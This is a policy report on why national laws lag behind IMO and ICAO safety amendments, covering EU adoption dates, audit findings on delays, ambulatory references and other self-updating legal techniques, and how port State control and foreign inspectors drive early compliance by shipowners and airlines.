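The European Union is a better source of dates than the audits. The EU writes most aviation safety rules for its member states, in regulations that apply directly as national law, but the member states are the parties to the Chicago Convention and file differences themselves. In October 2020, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020) advised them on what to file for 15 sets of amendments that ICAO's Council had adopted earlier that year. The proposal often states when the EU's own rules would catch up.

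Most of the lags in this table assume that the amendments became applicable in November 2020, in line with ICAO's usual timetable. For aeronautical charts, the Commission gave a date of 4 November 2021.

| Subject of the amendment | When the Commission expected EU rules to match | Planned domestic lag (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Aeronautical charts | During 2020 | None |
| Weather services, for many of the changes | By the third quarter of 2021 | Up to about 11 months |
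| Technical specifications for aerodromes | By the third quarter of 2021 | Up to about 11 months |
| Personnel licensing, including the supervision of trainee air traffic controllers | 2020 and 2021 | Up to about 14 months |
| Repeating back safety instructions to vehicle drivers at airports | By 2023 | Two years or more |
| Carrying a summary of certain oversight agreements on board | No plan to comply | No end date |

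The airport rule took longest because it involved more than one EU regulation. It requires drivers of vehicles at airports to repeat safety instructions to the air traffic controller, who has to check that they repeated them correctly. The Commission expected to publish the drivers' part by the end of 2020, but matching changes to the EU's general rules of the air, including the controller's part, would take until 2023.

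The last row reflects a disagreement between the Commission and ICAO, so counting it as a delay would be misleading. Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer safety duties to the country where its operator is based. ICAO wanted aircraft under such agreements to carry a certified summary for inspectors to see. The Commission considered this an administrative burden that had little to do with safety, especially as ICAO was building an online register of the agreements. It advised member states to file a difference and did not foresee any change to EU law.

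One difference arose only because of how the EU had worded its law. Its rules on aviation communications referred to two volumes of an ICAO annex as they stood after Amendment 89, but ICAO had already reached Amendment 92. Until the EU updated the reference, member states had to file differences on the provisions that had changed since Amendment 89.

Some differences were much older. In October 2020 the EU had still not adopted ICAO's standards on how far an aircraft may fly from the nearest airport where it could land in an emergency. Member states should already have filed a difference on these standards after an amendment that ICAO announced in 2014. The EU had kept earlier rules for twin-engined aircraft, which may have limited the effect on safety. The EU had also not adopted a standard on recording the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, and the Commission advised member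 states to keep a difference that dated from a 2018 amendment.

The EU seems to have planned on a lag of about a year or less for routine changes, and two years or more for changes that affect several regulations. The lag for routine changes is a little shorter than the one to two years that seemed reasonable for shipping. But these were planned dates, set during a pandemic, and Britain's shipping backlog shows how easily such plans slip. The Commission also had the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to prepare the changes, and many governments have no comparable help.

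### When the law is not what is late

An amended standard may have no effect because national law is late, but also because airlines are waiting for equipment or ICAO has postponed the date it set. Two well-known standards show how these causes differ.

Distress tracking requires an aircraft in trouble to transmit its position automatically, so that rescuers know where to look. EU law was early in this case. By October 2020 the EU already had a rule for certain aeroplanes receiving their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2023. ICAO's 2020 amendment brought its own standard closer to the EU rule, apparently by changing the starting date. EU member states still had to keep a difference on file, because the two rules used different thresholds for aircraft weight and number of seats.

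An early law was not enough to make the distress tracking system work. Manufacturers had to supply the equipment, and someone had to create a shared database for the positions of aircraft in distress. In 2022 the United States still cited distress tracking as an example of a standard that was hard to implement. ICAO's 2024 amendment then gave air traffic control a further role in the system.

Enforcement also lags. ICAO found that a third of states had not ensured that their airlines had proper systems for controlling flights. This category includes tracking aircraft and locating one in distress, but also other duties, such as assessing the risks of flying near conflict zones, so the figure may overstate the problem with tracking. For this standard, the EU had no domestic lag, the industry was short of equipment, and up to a third of states had an enforcement lag.

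ICAO itself moved the deadline for a future requirement it had adopted, that cockpit voice recorders keep the last 25 hours of sound. The longer recording gives investigators more to work with after an incident on a long flight. In October 2020, ICAO was preparing to postpone the requirement because of the pandemic, and the Commission proposed a common EU position on the change.

Postponing a standard's applicability date shortens the measured domestic lag, because the lag is counted from that date. A state without a rule on recorders becomes less late without doing anything. A state that introduced its rule for the original date may now be stricter than the standard and may have to file a category A difference. Investigators also have to wait longer for the recordings. Measuring how quickly a safety measure reaches aircraft therefore requires counting from the date of adoption as well.

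### The American complaint about impossible dates

In a working paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, the United States argued that ICAO had given some recent standards applicability dates that were "not achievable from the outset, on a global scale". Its examples were distress tracking, 25-hour voice recorders, electronic licences for aviation personnel, and performance standards for communication and surveillance.

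The paper says such standards take so long because manufacturers have to develop new equipment or adapt what is already on aircraft. Regulators also have to write requirements and guidance and set up enforcement, while somebody builds the supporting infrastructure and service providers introduce new procedures. Some of these steps depend on others, so one late supplier can delay several countries whose laws are ready. ICAO can change a published date only through another amendment.

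The United States wanted ICAO to map these dependencies before setting a date, and to ask governments and industry for help. It suggested that ICAO could issue some new measures as recommendations first and turn them into standards later. Another idea was to split a broad standard into several narrow ones with different dates, so the most urgent parts could start early.

The argument is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. It gives no dates for its four examples and leaves the search for root causes to ICAO. The United States also had an interest in the outcome, since it oversees a large share of the industry that builds the equipment. The United States accepted that applicability dates make people accountable and signal urgency. If ICAO waited until every manufacturer was ready, manufacturers would have less reason to hurry.

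Its complaint does affect how to read the other aviation evidence. Where ICAO set a date that was never achievable, some of the delay that looks like slow national government is due to ICAO's mistake. This applies mainly to standards that need new equipment. It does not explain why a state would be late in adopting a new definition of a flight plan, which was also part of the 2024 amendment.

The Assembly does not seem to have adopted the American proposal. The United States submitted its paper to the Technical Commission, one of the Assembly's main committees, and submitted the same text to ICAO's Executive Committee with Thailand as co-sponsor. Both versions included a draft resolution to replace Resolution A39-22, the Assembly's 2016 policy on making standards and reporting differences.

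ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 31* (2022), which contains the Technical Commission's response, discusses five other papers on how ICAO makes standards but does not mention the American paper. One of the five, from Bangladesh, covers the difficulty of incorporating complex standards into national regulations. The draft text notes that the Assembly was also considering the subject under the Executive Committee's agenda item. In an April 2024 letter to governments, ICAO still cited Resolution A39-22 as its policy on filing differences. That resolution would no longer have been in force if the Assembly had adopted the American draft.

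The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, raised the issue again in a paper for the next Assembly in 2025. According to ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 25* (2025), the Technical Commission supported "realistic applicability dates" and wanted ICAO to make sure that standards were feasible before adopting them. The Commission also wanted to avoid unnecessary delays to safety improvements, but did not say how ICAO should balance these aims.

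## Why is national law late, and can it be written to update itself?

Unrealistic dates and missing equipment explain some of the delay in aviation, but they don't explain why a ministry takes years to write a rule that needs no new equipment. Governments have told IMO and ICAO why they are late, and political scientists have studied the same problem in the European Union. There are several ways to write a national law so that it follows a treaty's amendments without a new instrument each time. They work well for some amendments, but constitutions and criminal law restrict their use.

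### Why ministries fall behind

Auditors of shipping administrations look for the root causes of each state's failings, which IMO groups into four main areas. In July 2026, an IMO sub-committee discussed an analysis of 112 audits from 2016 to 2024. The *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) by Bureau Veritas, a French company that surveys and certifies ships, picks out one cause in each area.

| Area | Cause | Share |
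|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | No policy in place | 60.1% |
| Legislation | No national provisions | 54.5% |
| Implementation | Too little technical capability | 47.5% |
| Management | Too few resources | 33.3% |

The shares add up to almost 200%, so each is probably a share of the causes within its own area, and they can't show whether money matters more than procedure. The figure for legislation explains the least, because a state that blames a failing on missing national provisions still has to explain why they are missing. Missing law is certainly common, since the provisions that states broke most often include the opening articles of SOLAS and MARPOL, which contain the general duty to put each treaty into effect.

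The lack of policies is more revealing, because it matches what auditors found in individual countries. One shipping administration had never properly assigned the job of publishing decrees, and some aviation authorities had no detailed instructions for handling ICAO's letters. An amendment usually reaches a government as a letter or circular. An official has to notice it, compare it with national law, find a lawyer to draft the change and get a minister to sign it. If nobody is assigned to watch for amendments, the lawyer who would draft the change may not hear about one until an auditor asks about it.

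Both organizations also report a shortage of people who can write the rules. ICAO requires states to give their aviation authorities enough money and qualified staff, and recommends using pay and working conditions to retain them. At the end of 2024, states scored 63.21% on qualified technical staff, the third-lowest of the eight elements of safety oversight. That score covers inspectors and other specialists, so it is only indirect evidence about legal drafters. But drafters usually need a specialist to explain a technical rule, and a small authority may have only one who can.

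Britain has far more lawyers and specialists than most countries, yet it was up to 18 years late with fire safety amendments it had supported at IMO. In the Hansard record of the debate, the transport minister, Baroness Vere, blamed competing priorities, while Lord Greenway suspected "a certain amount of sloppiness in the department". Nobody suggested that the government had disliked the rules. Vere said the department was now preparing for amendments still under negotiation, but she thought parliamentary procedure would make a short delay inevitable in some cases.

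### Unable or unwilling?

Researchers have better statistics on late law in the European Union, where the European Commission keeps count. An EU directive sets out what national law must achieve and gives member states a deadline for writing it. The Commission can take a state that misses the deadline to court, and the court can eventually fine it. Governments still miss deadlines. Kaeding (2008), in *Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead*, reports that in 2006 the Commission was still waiting for 772 notifications of national measures. Of the directives on the EU's internal market, 144 (9%) had not been implemented in at least one country. If each missing notification represents one directive in one country, the average overdue directive was overdue in about five countries.

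Political scientist Michael Kaeding concentrated on transport. *Legal Borders in the EU?* (Kaeding 2007) presented data on all EU transport law from 1957 to 2004 and on the measures that implemented it in France, Germany, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. His 2008 article found that almost 70% of national legal instruments in transport had caused problems. He classified transposition as on time, slightly late or very late because he suspected that short and long delays had different causes.

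Kaeding explains the delays as what economists call a war of attrition, fought inside the government. Ministers and civil servants must agree on the new national law but disagree about who should bear its burden, so each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Waiting becomes riskier after the deadline because the Commission may go to court. Kaeding expected longer delays when more people had to agree, when the directive left more choices open, and when the deadline was short.

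One of Kaeding's examples, a 2001 directive on access to railway lines and the charges for using them, left six issues open to national interpretation. Even two options on each issue would give a government 64 possible combinations, and he puts the number at 240. Most IMO amendments leave far fewer choices, which should make them easier to transpose.

He found that features of the directive, such as the discretion it left and the time it allowed, explained short delays. Long delays had domestic explanations, including the number of actors who could block a decision and whether the government had bundled several directives into one national instrument. Elections and accidents in the sector also affected the timing.

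Bundling amendments saves work, but the oldest amendment may have to wait until the newest is ready. Britain's fire regulations, for example, brought in nearly two decades of amendments together.

In Kaeding's model, delay comes more from unwillingness than from incapacity, since both sides could agree sooner if they chose to. Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and Sprungk tested both explanations on a wider range of EU cases in *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010) and found support for each. States with inefficient bureaucracies broke EU law more often, and so did powerful states, apparently because they could resist pressure.

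When governments are unwilling to update their shipping and aviation law, they rarely oppose the rule itself, or they would object to more amendments than they do. More often, it seems that their lawyers put off technical regulations year after year to do work that a minister cares about. Governments also have less reason to hurry than they do under EU law, because IMO cannot fine them for being late. More staff would help, but they could be assigned to other work too. A more reliable remedy is to write the law so that the ministry has less to do each time the treaty changes.

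### Britain's fire rules now follow the treaty

Ambulatory references do this most directly. Under Section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which Parliament added in 2015, ministers who make shipping regulations can refer to an international text as modified from time to time. The fire regulations of 2023 use that power in three steps:

1. The regulations require ships to meet SOLAS's fire chapter, with direct references to most of its provisions, and create offences for breaking them.
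2. IMO amends the chapter by tacit acceptance.
3. On the day the amendment enters into force, the British references point to the amended text. A shipowner who ignores the new requirement commits an offence under the regulations of 2023.

The domestic lag is therefore zero for any amendment the references cover. Vere told the Lords that the references cover "the vast majority" of the chapter's requirements, so officials still have to check whether each amendment is covered.

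The technique did not reduce the backlog by itself. Ministers had the power for eight years before they used it for fire safety, because somebody still had to write the regulations that contained the references. A country that is 15 years behind has to catch up once before its law can update itself.

Automatic updating also creates a new risk for governments that do not keep track of amendments. With an ambulatory reference, their law changes on the right day instead of falling out of date as it did under the old method, but their inspectors may keep using last year's checklist because nobody has told them about the change. The ministry still has to study each amendment before the objection window closes, because if the government does not object, the amendment now changes domestic law as well as the country's international obligations.

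### Orders, up-to-date versions and airworthiness directives

A parliament can instead give the government power to change the rules by order. Section 60 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 allows an Air Navigation Order to carry out the Chicago Convention, its annexes and any amendments to them. When ICAO amends an annex, officials draft a change to the order and ministers approve it, without a new act of Parliament.

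The US Controlled Substances Act goes further. If certain drug treaties require the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General must issue an order controlling it. The order does not need the scientific findings or the opportunity for a hearing that the act normally requires.

These powers make it quicker to change the law, but someone still has to use them. Most of Britain's overdue shipping rules were instruments that ministers could make under existing acts, so a delegated power does not guarantee speed. Drafting the power too narrowly also causes problems. For example, a legal review forced the Department for Transport to withdraw its maritime labour regulations.

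The European Union uses a form of ambulatory reference in its law on port State control. Directive 2009/16/EC defines the conventions that inspectors enforce, including SOLAS and MARPOL, as the conventions and their amendments "in their up-to-date version". Each member state had to put the directive into national law once. When SOLAS changes, an inspector in Rotterdam can check ships against the new text without waiting for a new directive.

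This depends on national drafters copying the definition faithfully. If a member state lists particular amendments in its own statute, its law will stay tied to those amendments even as the directive takes in later ones. The same thing happened in the EU's own aviation law, where the communications rules still cited a version of an ICAO annex that was three amendments out of date.

Airworthiness directives separate the legal duty from its details. A directive is an order from an aviation authority to fix a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, engine or other part. US federal regulations impose a permanent duty not to operate an aircraft that fails to meet an applicable directive. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the details by issuing directives, usually after public comment but without it in an emergency.

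On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them. Flying in breach of a directive was already illegal, so no one had to create a new offence.

Of the four techniques, this is the only one that leaves the decision with a national expert body. A ministry could apply a treaty amendment this way by giving an authority the power to issue binding directives and telling it to follow the treaty. The authority could then add practical details that treaties leave out, such as which test to use, and correct any that turned out to be wrong. But it could also act late, or decide that an amendment was not worth adopting.

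ICAO does not object in principle to rules of this kind. Its standards require national regulations that conform to the annexes, but it uses "regulations" broadly to include instructions, directives and orders. Any of these forms will do if the rule binds the people it covers. A government that sends every technical change through its parliament usually does so by choice or because its constitution requires it.

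### What American courts and agencies can accept

Self-updating law is difficult in the United States. The leading case is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2006. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the chemical by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. At later meetings the parties decided what counted as critical, how much each country could use, and when users should draw on existing stocks.

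The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed some production and use to continue. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted, and that the Clean Air Act, which puts the treaty into American law, required the agency to follow those decisions.

The court ruled against the NRDC. It regarded the decisions as political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce as law. Treating them as law would mean that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or had let other countries change a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges thought either would raise serious constitutional questions, so they interpreted the Clean Air Act to avoid those questions. They did not decide whether Congress could make such decisions binding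 by clearly saying so.

The ruling may not apply to tacit amendments. The parties' decisions on methyl bromide filled in the details of an exemption, whereas a tacit amendment changes the treaty's text through a procedure the Senate accepted with the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's parties can also change its limits faster by making "adjustments" to the schedules for phasing out chemicals, which bind every party six months after notification without ratification. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include these adjustments, and it requires the EPA to speed up its schedule if the parties adopt a faster one.

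Negotiators who want a treaty's updates to count in American courts would therefore do better to have them made as formal amendments than as decisions of a meeting. They would also need Congress to mention future amendments in the treaty's implementing statute. Even then, the outcome in court would be uncertain, because no court has settled the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

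American agencies face a more definite limit. They often incorporate an outside document by reference, which gives it the force of a regulation without printing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under federal rules, the Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation, and the approval covers only the edition the agency submitted, not later amendments. If a Coast Guard regulation incorporates a 2020 edition of an IMO code and IMO then amends the code, the regulation still refers to the 2020 edition until the Coast Guard changes it.

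Congress can write an ambulatory reference, one that takes in later amendments, into a statute, though it does not let agencies do the same in their rules. For example, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships defines MARPOL to include amendments that have entered into force for the United States. The Act makes it unlawful to violate the convention, and a knowing violation is a felony.

### Publishing a rule before punishing anyone for it

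Criminal penalties require more care because people must be able to find out what the law forbids. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars punishment for an act that was not a crime when it was committed. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to require criminal law to be accessible and reasonably predictable. An ambulatory reference can fail that test if the current text is hard to find or too vague.

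In *Heinrich* (2009), the EU's top court held that an unpublished annex to an EU regulation could not impose obligations on individuals, even though the regulation itself was public and the EU had adopted both texts properly. Gottfried Heinrich had tried to board a plane in Vienna with tennis rackets in his hand luggage, and airport staff stopped him under the regulation. The annex listed the banned articles, but the EU had kept the amended version secret for security reasons.

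Amendments to shipping treaties are public, but the current version can be awkward to find. IMO sells consolidated editions of its main conventions, and a reader may need to combine an edition with several later resolutions to work out what the law requires today. A large shipping company can pay a classification society to do this, but the owner of a single small cargo ship may struggle.

A maritime authority can reduce the problem at little cost by publishing a notice whenever the treaty changes, with the new text and the date it takes effect. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency already sends the industry such notices. The FAA sends emergency airworthiness directives directly to the operators it knows are affected, so they have actual notice before the text appears in the Federal Register.

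Vagueness is harder to fix. Many IMO provisions require equipment or arrangements to be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", so the flag State's maritime authority decides what is good enough. If a new rule requires a ventilation system to meet that test, an ambulatory reference brings the phrase into national law but not a standard for the ventilation. A shipowner can't know whether the system is legal until the authority decides, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving an offence. According to Bureau Veritas, the IMO sub-committee set up a group in July 2026 to draft guidelines on such provisions.

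Some constitutions also restrict who may decide what is a crime. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a penalty clause in a law on beef labelling. The clause made it an offence to break certain EU rules but let a ministry specify which ones. The court held that parliament itself had to define the offence clearly enough.

Governments can usually avoid these problems by keeping the offence and the maximum penalty in national law and leaving only the technical content to the treaty. For example, parliament makes it a crime to run a ship without the required fire protection, and IMO decides how thick the insulation has to be. Germany's ruling shows that the division has to be clear. This approach works less well when an amendment creates a new kind of duty that the existing offence doesn't describe.

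### Does parliament lose control?

A parliament that approves an ambulatory reference agrees to future rules it has not seen. Officials from its own government will have a say in those rules, but so will officials from every other country at the meeting. If Britain had to make a new regulation for each change, Parliament could refuse it, because even the weakest common procedure gives either House 40 days to annul a regulation. An amendment that takes effect through an ambulatory reference produces no British instrument for either House to annul.

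The usual parliamentary check on treaties does not seem to cover tacit amendments either. British ministers generally have to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, but the government accepts a tacit amendment by doing nothing, so there is no ratification to delay.

Three peers commented on the new references in the fire debate, and none raised this objection. Lord Greenway hoped they would end "all this complaining about delay", and Baroness Randerson called automatic updating "so sensible". Lord Berkeley asked the minister to explain what "ambulatory" meant. Baroness Scott came closest to the underlying issue when she said, according to Hansard, that countries give up the right to fully determine their shipping laws in return for a safe and competitive industry. She thought this exchange reasonable and was annoyed that Britain had not kept its side of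 it.

Political parties do not divide over fire dampers and insulation, so we can infer little from the lack of opposition about how a parliament would react to automatic changes in rules that cost a major industry billions, or that many voters care about. The objection is stronger when an amendment settles a question of policy, such as how much risk the public should accept, than when it updates a test method.

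Part of the answer is that parliaments have less control to lose than it seems. By the time the fire regulations reached the Lords, SOLAS had bound Britain to the amendments, in some cases for more than 15 years. The House could approve or reject the draft but not change it. Rejection would have left British law further out of line with the treaty without releasing Britain from it.

A parliamentary veto is much more useful during the objection window. The minister could send each amendment to a committee when IMO adopts it, with an explanation of what it would change at home. Under SOLAS, the committee would have at least a year to ask the government to object. If the government objected in time, the amendment would not bind the country, and the law could exclude it from the ambulatory reference. Parliament would have to find time for this, but it could concentrate on the few amendments that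 raise political questions.

Aviation law leaves more room for a late veto than shipping treaties do. If a parliament rejects an ICAO standard after the window closes, its country is not in breach, provided the government files a difference in time.

When the EU began citing conventions in their up-to-date versions, it kept the power to exclude an amendment from its maritime law. Regulation 2099/2002 allows this if there is a manifest risk that the amendment would lower European standards or conflict with EU legislation. A committee of member-state representatives takes part in the decision. The procedure protects the EU from a bad amendment, but it puts governments and the Commission in control rather than an elected parliament.

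Another compromise is a notice period, in which an amendment could take effect in national law 60 days after the ministry publishes it, unless parliament votes against it. National law would lag by 60 days if the ministry published the amendment on the day it entered into force, but publishing soon after adoption would add no delay because the notice period would run during the objection window. National law would still fall behind if the ministry forgot to publish, so the law could set a latest date after which the amendment applies anyway, as long as the public can find the text.

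For technical amendments, the case for ambulatory references seems clearly stronger than the case against them. Without them, Britain's Parliament had full formal control over fire safety rules for a long period but used it on none of the amendments, because no minister had brought them forward. The argument is closer for amendments that create major new duties, and a parliament can reasonably insist on voting on those.

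### The delays that remain

Even the best-drafted reference can update national law only on the subjects it covers. A new chapter or treaty may need new powers, and officials need time to work out new offences and penalties. Both problems held up instruments in Britain.

Most of the other delay comes after the law has changed. In the analysis of 112 audits, 52% of the shortcomings in enforcement came from a lack of any enforcement measures, 17.4% from weak control and monitoring programmes, and 14.2% from a shortage of qualified and trained staff. A reference clause doesn't train surveyors or fund patrol boats. It may even lengthen the enforcement lag at first, because the law changes on the earliest possible day but inspectors learn about the change no faster than before.

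A government could update its law quickly by adopting a well-written reference to the international rules, and still need years to recruit inspectors who understand those rules. ICAO's way of checking progress reflects this difference. ICAO can verify some corrections without visiting the country, but mainly those to laws, regulations, policies and procedures, which a state can send as documents. For most other corrections, it needs to send a team.

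Shipyards and equipment makers also need time, and older ships may not have to comply until their next survey. Legal drafting cannot shorten these periods.

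## Do companies comply before national law catches up?

A late statute does less harm if the companies it covers already follow the new rule. Ships and aircraft cross borders, and the countries they visit may enforce an amended rule from its international date, even if the owner's government has not yet enacted it. A British cargo ship that trades with Rotterdam needs equipment that will pass inspection there. If most companies reason this way, ships may become safer long before their own governments update the law. British transport ministers used this argument to defend their backlog, and it is at least partly right.

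### Who checks a ship if its own government is behind

Many shipowners deal with a classification society more often than with a government inspector. These societies are private bodies that write technical standards for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them. Flag States also authorise them to carry out the surveys that SOLAS and MARPOL require and to issue the certificates. One society may work for dozens of flag States, so it has good reason to train its surveyors on IMO's current text rather than keep an old checklist for each country whose law is out of date.

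The societies also pass on news of changes. In *Technical Circular No. 56* (2016), the Indian society IRClass told shipowners when new rules on seafarers' certificates would apply and attached IMO's own circular. But a society gets its fees from the owner and its authority from the flag State, so it is not a fully independent check on either.

Port State control is harder for an owner to influence. European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Each country's inspectors apply the amendments that country has accepted, so a shipowner cannot use the flag State's late law as an excuse. The agreement, published in the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, also requires each country to arrange for pilots and port authorities to report dangerous defects they notice in their normal work.

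Problems found on a ship in one port can affect how other ports treat it. In Hansard's *Draft Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026), the minister Keir Mather said that the Paris MoU countries share intelligence about substandard ships, choose which ships to inspect based on risk, and can ban persistent offenders from their ports.

Owners can't escape these inspections by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty. Article 3 of MARPOL, in the text hosted by the University of Oslo, applies the convention to ships that fly a party's flag. Article 5 requires parties to apply the convention's requirements to all other ships as far as necessary to ensure that those ships receive "no more favourable treatment".

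Insurers add some pressure to comply. Most large shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual associations called P&I clubs, which normally cover a ship only if it keeps its classification and certificates. Club rules also commonly require the ship to meet its flag State's legal requirements. If the flag State's law is outdated, it may require less than the amended treaty does, which weakens insurance as a substitute for national law.

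Foreign governments have similar power over airlines. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that files a difference can therefore keep its own rule at home, but its airlines may have trouble abroad. Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, gives an example from a former president of the ICAO commission that prepares the standards. France strictly applied ICAO's age limit of 60 for pilots, and it sometimes refused to let British flights into its airspace because one of the pilots was older.

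The United States, China, the EU and several other governments also require foreign airlines to obtain a safety authorisation before flying there. The EU publishes a list of airlines it has banned, while an American programme assesses how well each airline's home government oversees safety. A careful airline can therefore be barred from opening new routes to the United States because its regulator is weak, which gives it a reason to press for better regulation at home.

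Foreign regulators face limits on what they can demand. Ratajczyk recounts that the EU's aviation safety agency once proposed holding foreign airlines to requirements above ICAO's standards, but dropped the idea after operators complained that it would not respect the Chicago Convention.

### Britain's ships were "mostly in compliance"

Britain's 2023 fire regulations for ships are a good test of the argument because they came so late. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023* (2023) lists the date on which each of the 20 IMO resolutions took effect. The oldest took effect on 1 July 2004, nearly 19 years before British law adopted it, and the average delay was about ten years. Yet the memorandum reports that routine surveys had found ships "mostly in compliance" with the updated rules, since ships that fell short risked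 detention in overseas ports.

This evidence comes from inspections by surveyors from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and outside surveyors it had authorised. But the finding covers only ships owned by members of the industry bodies that the department had consulted, and companies that join such bodies may well be better run than average. The amendments affected 440 British-flagged ships, of which 116 had no British owner. Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, speaking for Labour, asked how many ships did not comply and what they lacked. The minister, Baroness Vere, did not give a number in the debate.

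Vere gave other evidence, recorded in Hansard. She said the vast majority of the ships traded internationally and that their builders would have had the new rules in mind. The agency had been advising owners about the amendments before they became British law. Since 2015, 21 British ships had been detained for fire-related failings, but none for breaking the fire chapter of SOLAS.

The detention figures are hard to interpret. Vere did not explain which fire-related failings fell outside the fire chapter, or say which countries had detained the ships. Inspectors also reserve detention for serious problems, and may just tell an owner to replace a missing radio or breathing apparatus. We would expect few detentions if compliance was good, but also if inspectors were mostly looking at other things. A better test would be to count how many ships inspected in the first few months after an amendment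 already had the new equipment. Neither the ministers nor their critics produced such a count.

Baroness Randerson was not reassured, because some of the amendments concerned the materials used to build ships. She raised the possibility of a disaster at sea like the fatal 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block where combustible cladding spread the flames. She had no reason to believe that British ships contained dangerous materials, but pointed out that nobody had evidence either way.

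Vere's fallback was the general safety offences in the Merchant Shipping Act, but she cited no prosecution that used them to enforce one of the missing amendments. It is hard to tell whether these powers ever made an owner install anything.

Baroness Scott accepted the department's explanation that fear of detention abroad was keeping British ships up to standard, but argued that Britain therefore "has been relying on other countries to enforce these regulations". She thought this damaged its reputation as a maritime nation.

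Relying on foreign inspectors also poses a practical problem, because it works only if other governments have updated their own laws. Britain, with its own law out of date, was giving less help in return. In Hansard's *Draft Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023 Debate* (2023), the minister Richard Holden said the regulations would let Britain enforce the requirements that British ships already faced in foreign ports. He expected this to put British and foreign operators on a more equal footing, which suggests that the delay had put British companies at a disadvantage.

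### The ships that stay at home

Foreign inspectors can't do much about ships that never leave British waters. In the September 2021 debate on air pollution (Hansard), Vere estimated that the new sulphur regulations would cost British-owned ships operating only domestically about £2 million a year. The regulations should have added almost nothing to the costs of ships already burning the cleaner fuel, so some of these ships had probably not switched 20 months after the limit took effect worldwide. But the department may have measured the cost against the old legal limit rather than the fuel the ships were using, and Vere didn't say which.

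Many ships that did travel had changed their fuel early. Greenway said that British ships had largely adapted already to the stricter limits in emission control areas such as the North Sea, where ships must burn fuel with no more than 0.1% sulphur.

Early compliance can also delay the law. According to Randerson, the department had given the overdue legislation low priority partly because operators tended to follow IMO's rules anyway. When large international companies comply early, a ministry can more easily postpone a law that it also needs for domestic ferries and less careful owners.

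### A captain in a Marseille court

A gap in national law is most obvious when a government wants to punish someone. British inspectors could not seek fines over dirty fuel until the 2021 regulations. But Vere said court action was extremely rare in any case, so the gap may have blocked few prosecutions. A French case shows how legal uncertainty can complicate a prosecution that does go ahead.

In March 2018, a spot check found that the cruise ship *Azura* had fuel containing 1.68% sulphur. The European limit was 1.5% for passenger ships on regular services, while IMO's worldwide limit was still 3.5%. A court in Marseille fined the captain, Evans Hoyt, €100,000 that November. It was the first such ruling in France, according to AFP's *French court fines P&O captain over polluting fuel* (2018).

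The ship's operator blamed the French government and appealed. In a statement quoted by Seatrade Cruise News, it said the environment ministry had explicitly told the cruise industry that the rule would not apply to cruise ships. It added that the law "has still not been properly implemented".

In December 2022, more than four years after the inspection, France's highest criminal court ruled on what appears to be the same dispute (Cour de cassation, 2022). A captain had argued that French law did not define clearly enough which passenger ships provided "regular services" to EU ports. The judges answered by interpreting the French offence in the light of the EU's directive on sulphur in fuel.

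This case is only indirect evidence about IMO amendments, because the rule came from an EU directive. But it shows a large international operator using fuel above the limit when it believed the national government would not apply the rule. The prosecutor accused the company of trying to save money. The company said the captain had used the fuel in good faith on its instructions, so by both accounts the company chose the fuel. The operator was open to inspection in many countries, but it still did not follow the stricter reading of the law.

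### Six months of leniency for seafarers

Foreign inspectors can also delay a rule's effect if they all agree to enforce it leniently. This happened with the Manila revision of seafarers' training rules, whose transition period ended on 1 January 2017. From then on, seafarers were supposed to carry certificates that met the new requirements.

Many seafarers did not have the required documents in time. Standard Club's *Compliance with the 2010 Manila Amendments to the STCW Convention*, an alert from a liability insurer, blamed governments' limited capacity to process documents for the large number of seafarers who needed them. London P&I Club's *Training requirements compliance with 2010 Manila Amendments* added that many seafarers were at sea when the deadline passed.

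On 5 December 2016, less than four weeks before the deadline, IMO recommended that inspectors take a practical approach until 1 July 2017 towards seafarers whose documents had met the old requirements. IMCA's *IMO guidance relating to seafarers who hold certificates and documents* (2016), a notice from an association of marine contractors, stressed that IMO had not delayed the amendments, so the legal deadline was still 1 January 2017.

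In practice, the deadline moved by six months in many ports. Under Paris MoU's *Inspection of Certification for Seafarers under STCW after 1 January 2017* (2016), inspectors who found an outdated certificate would not detain the ship during that period. The US Coast Guard took a similar approach, according to ABS's *US will follow IMO recommendation for enforcement of STCW 2010 amendments*, and IMO made a matching recommendation to the classification societies that issue safety management certificates. So the outside bodies that might have enforced the rule ahead of a slow government all eased enforcement at the same time.

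A shipowner still could not rely on the extra six months everywhere. In *Manila amendments and how they affect seafarer training and certificates*, the British government warned seafarers that it could not guarantee how foreign inspectors would behave. A company whose ships called at unfamiliar ports was therefore safer meeting the original date if it could.

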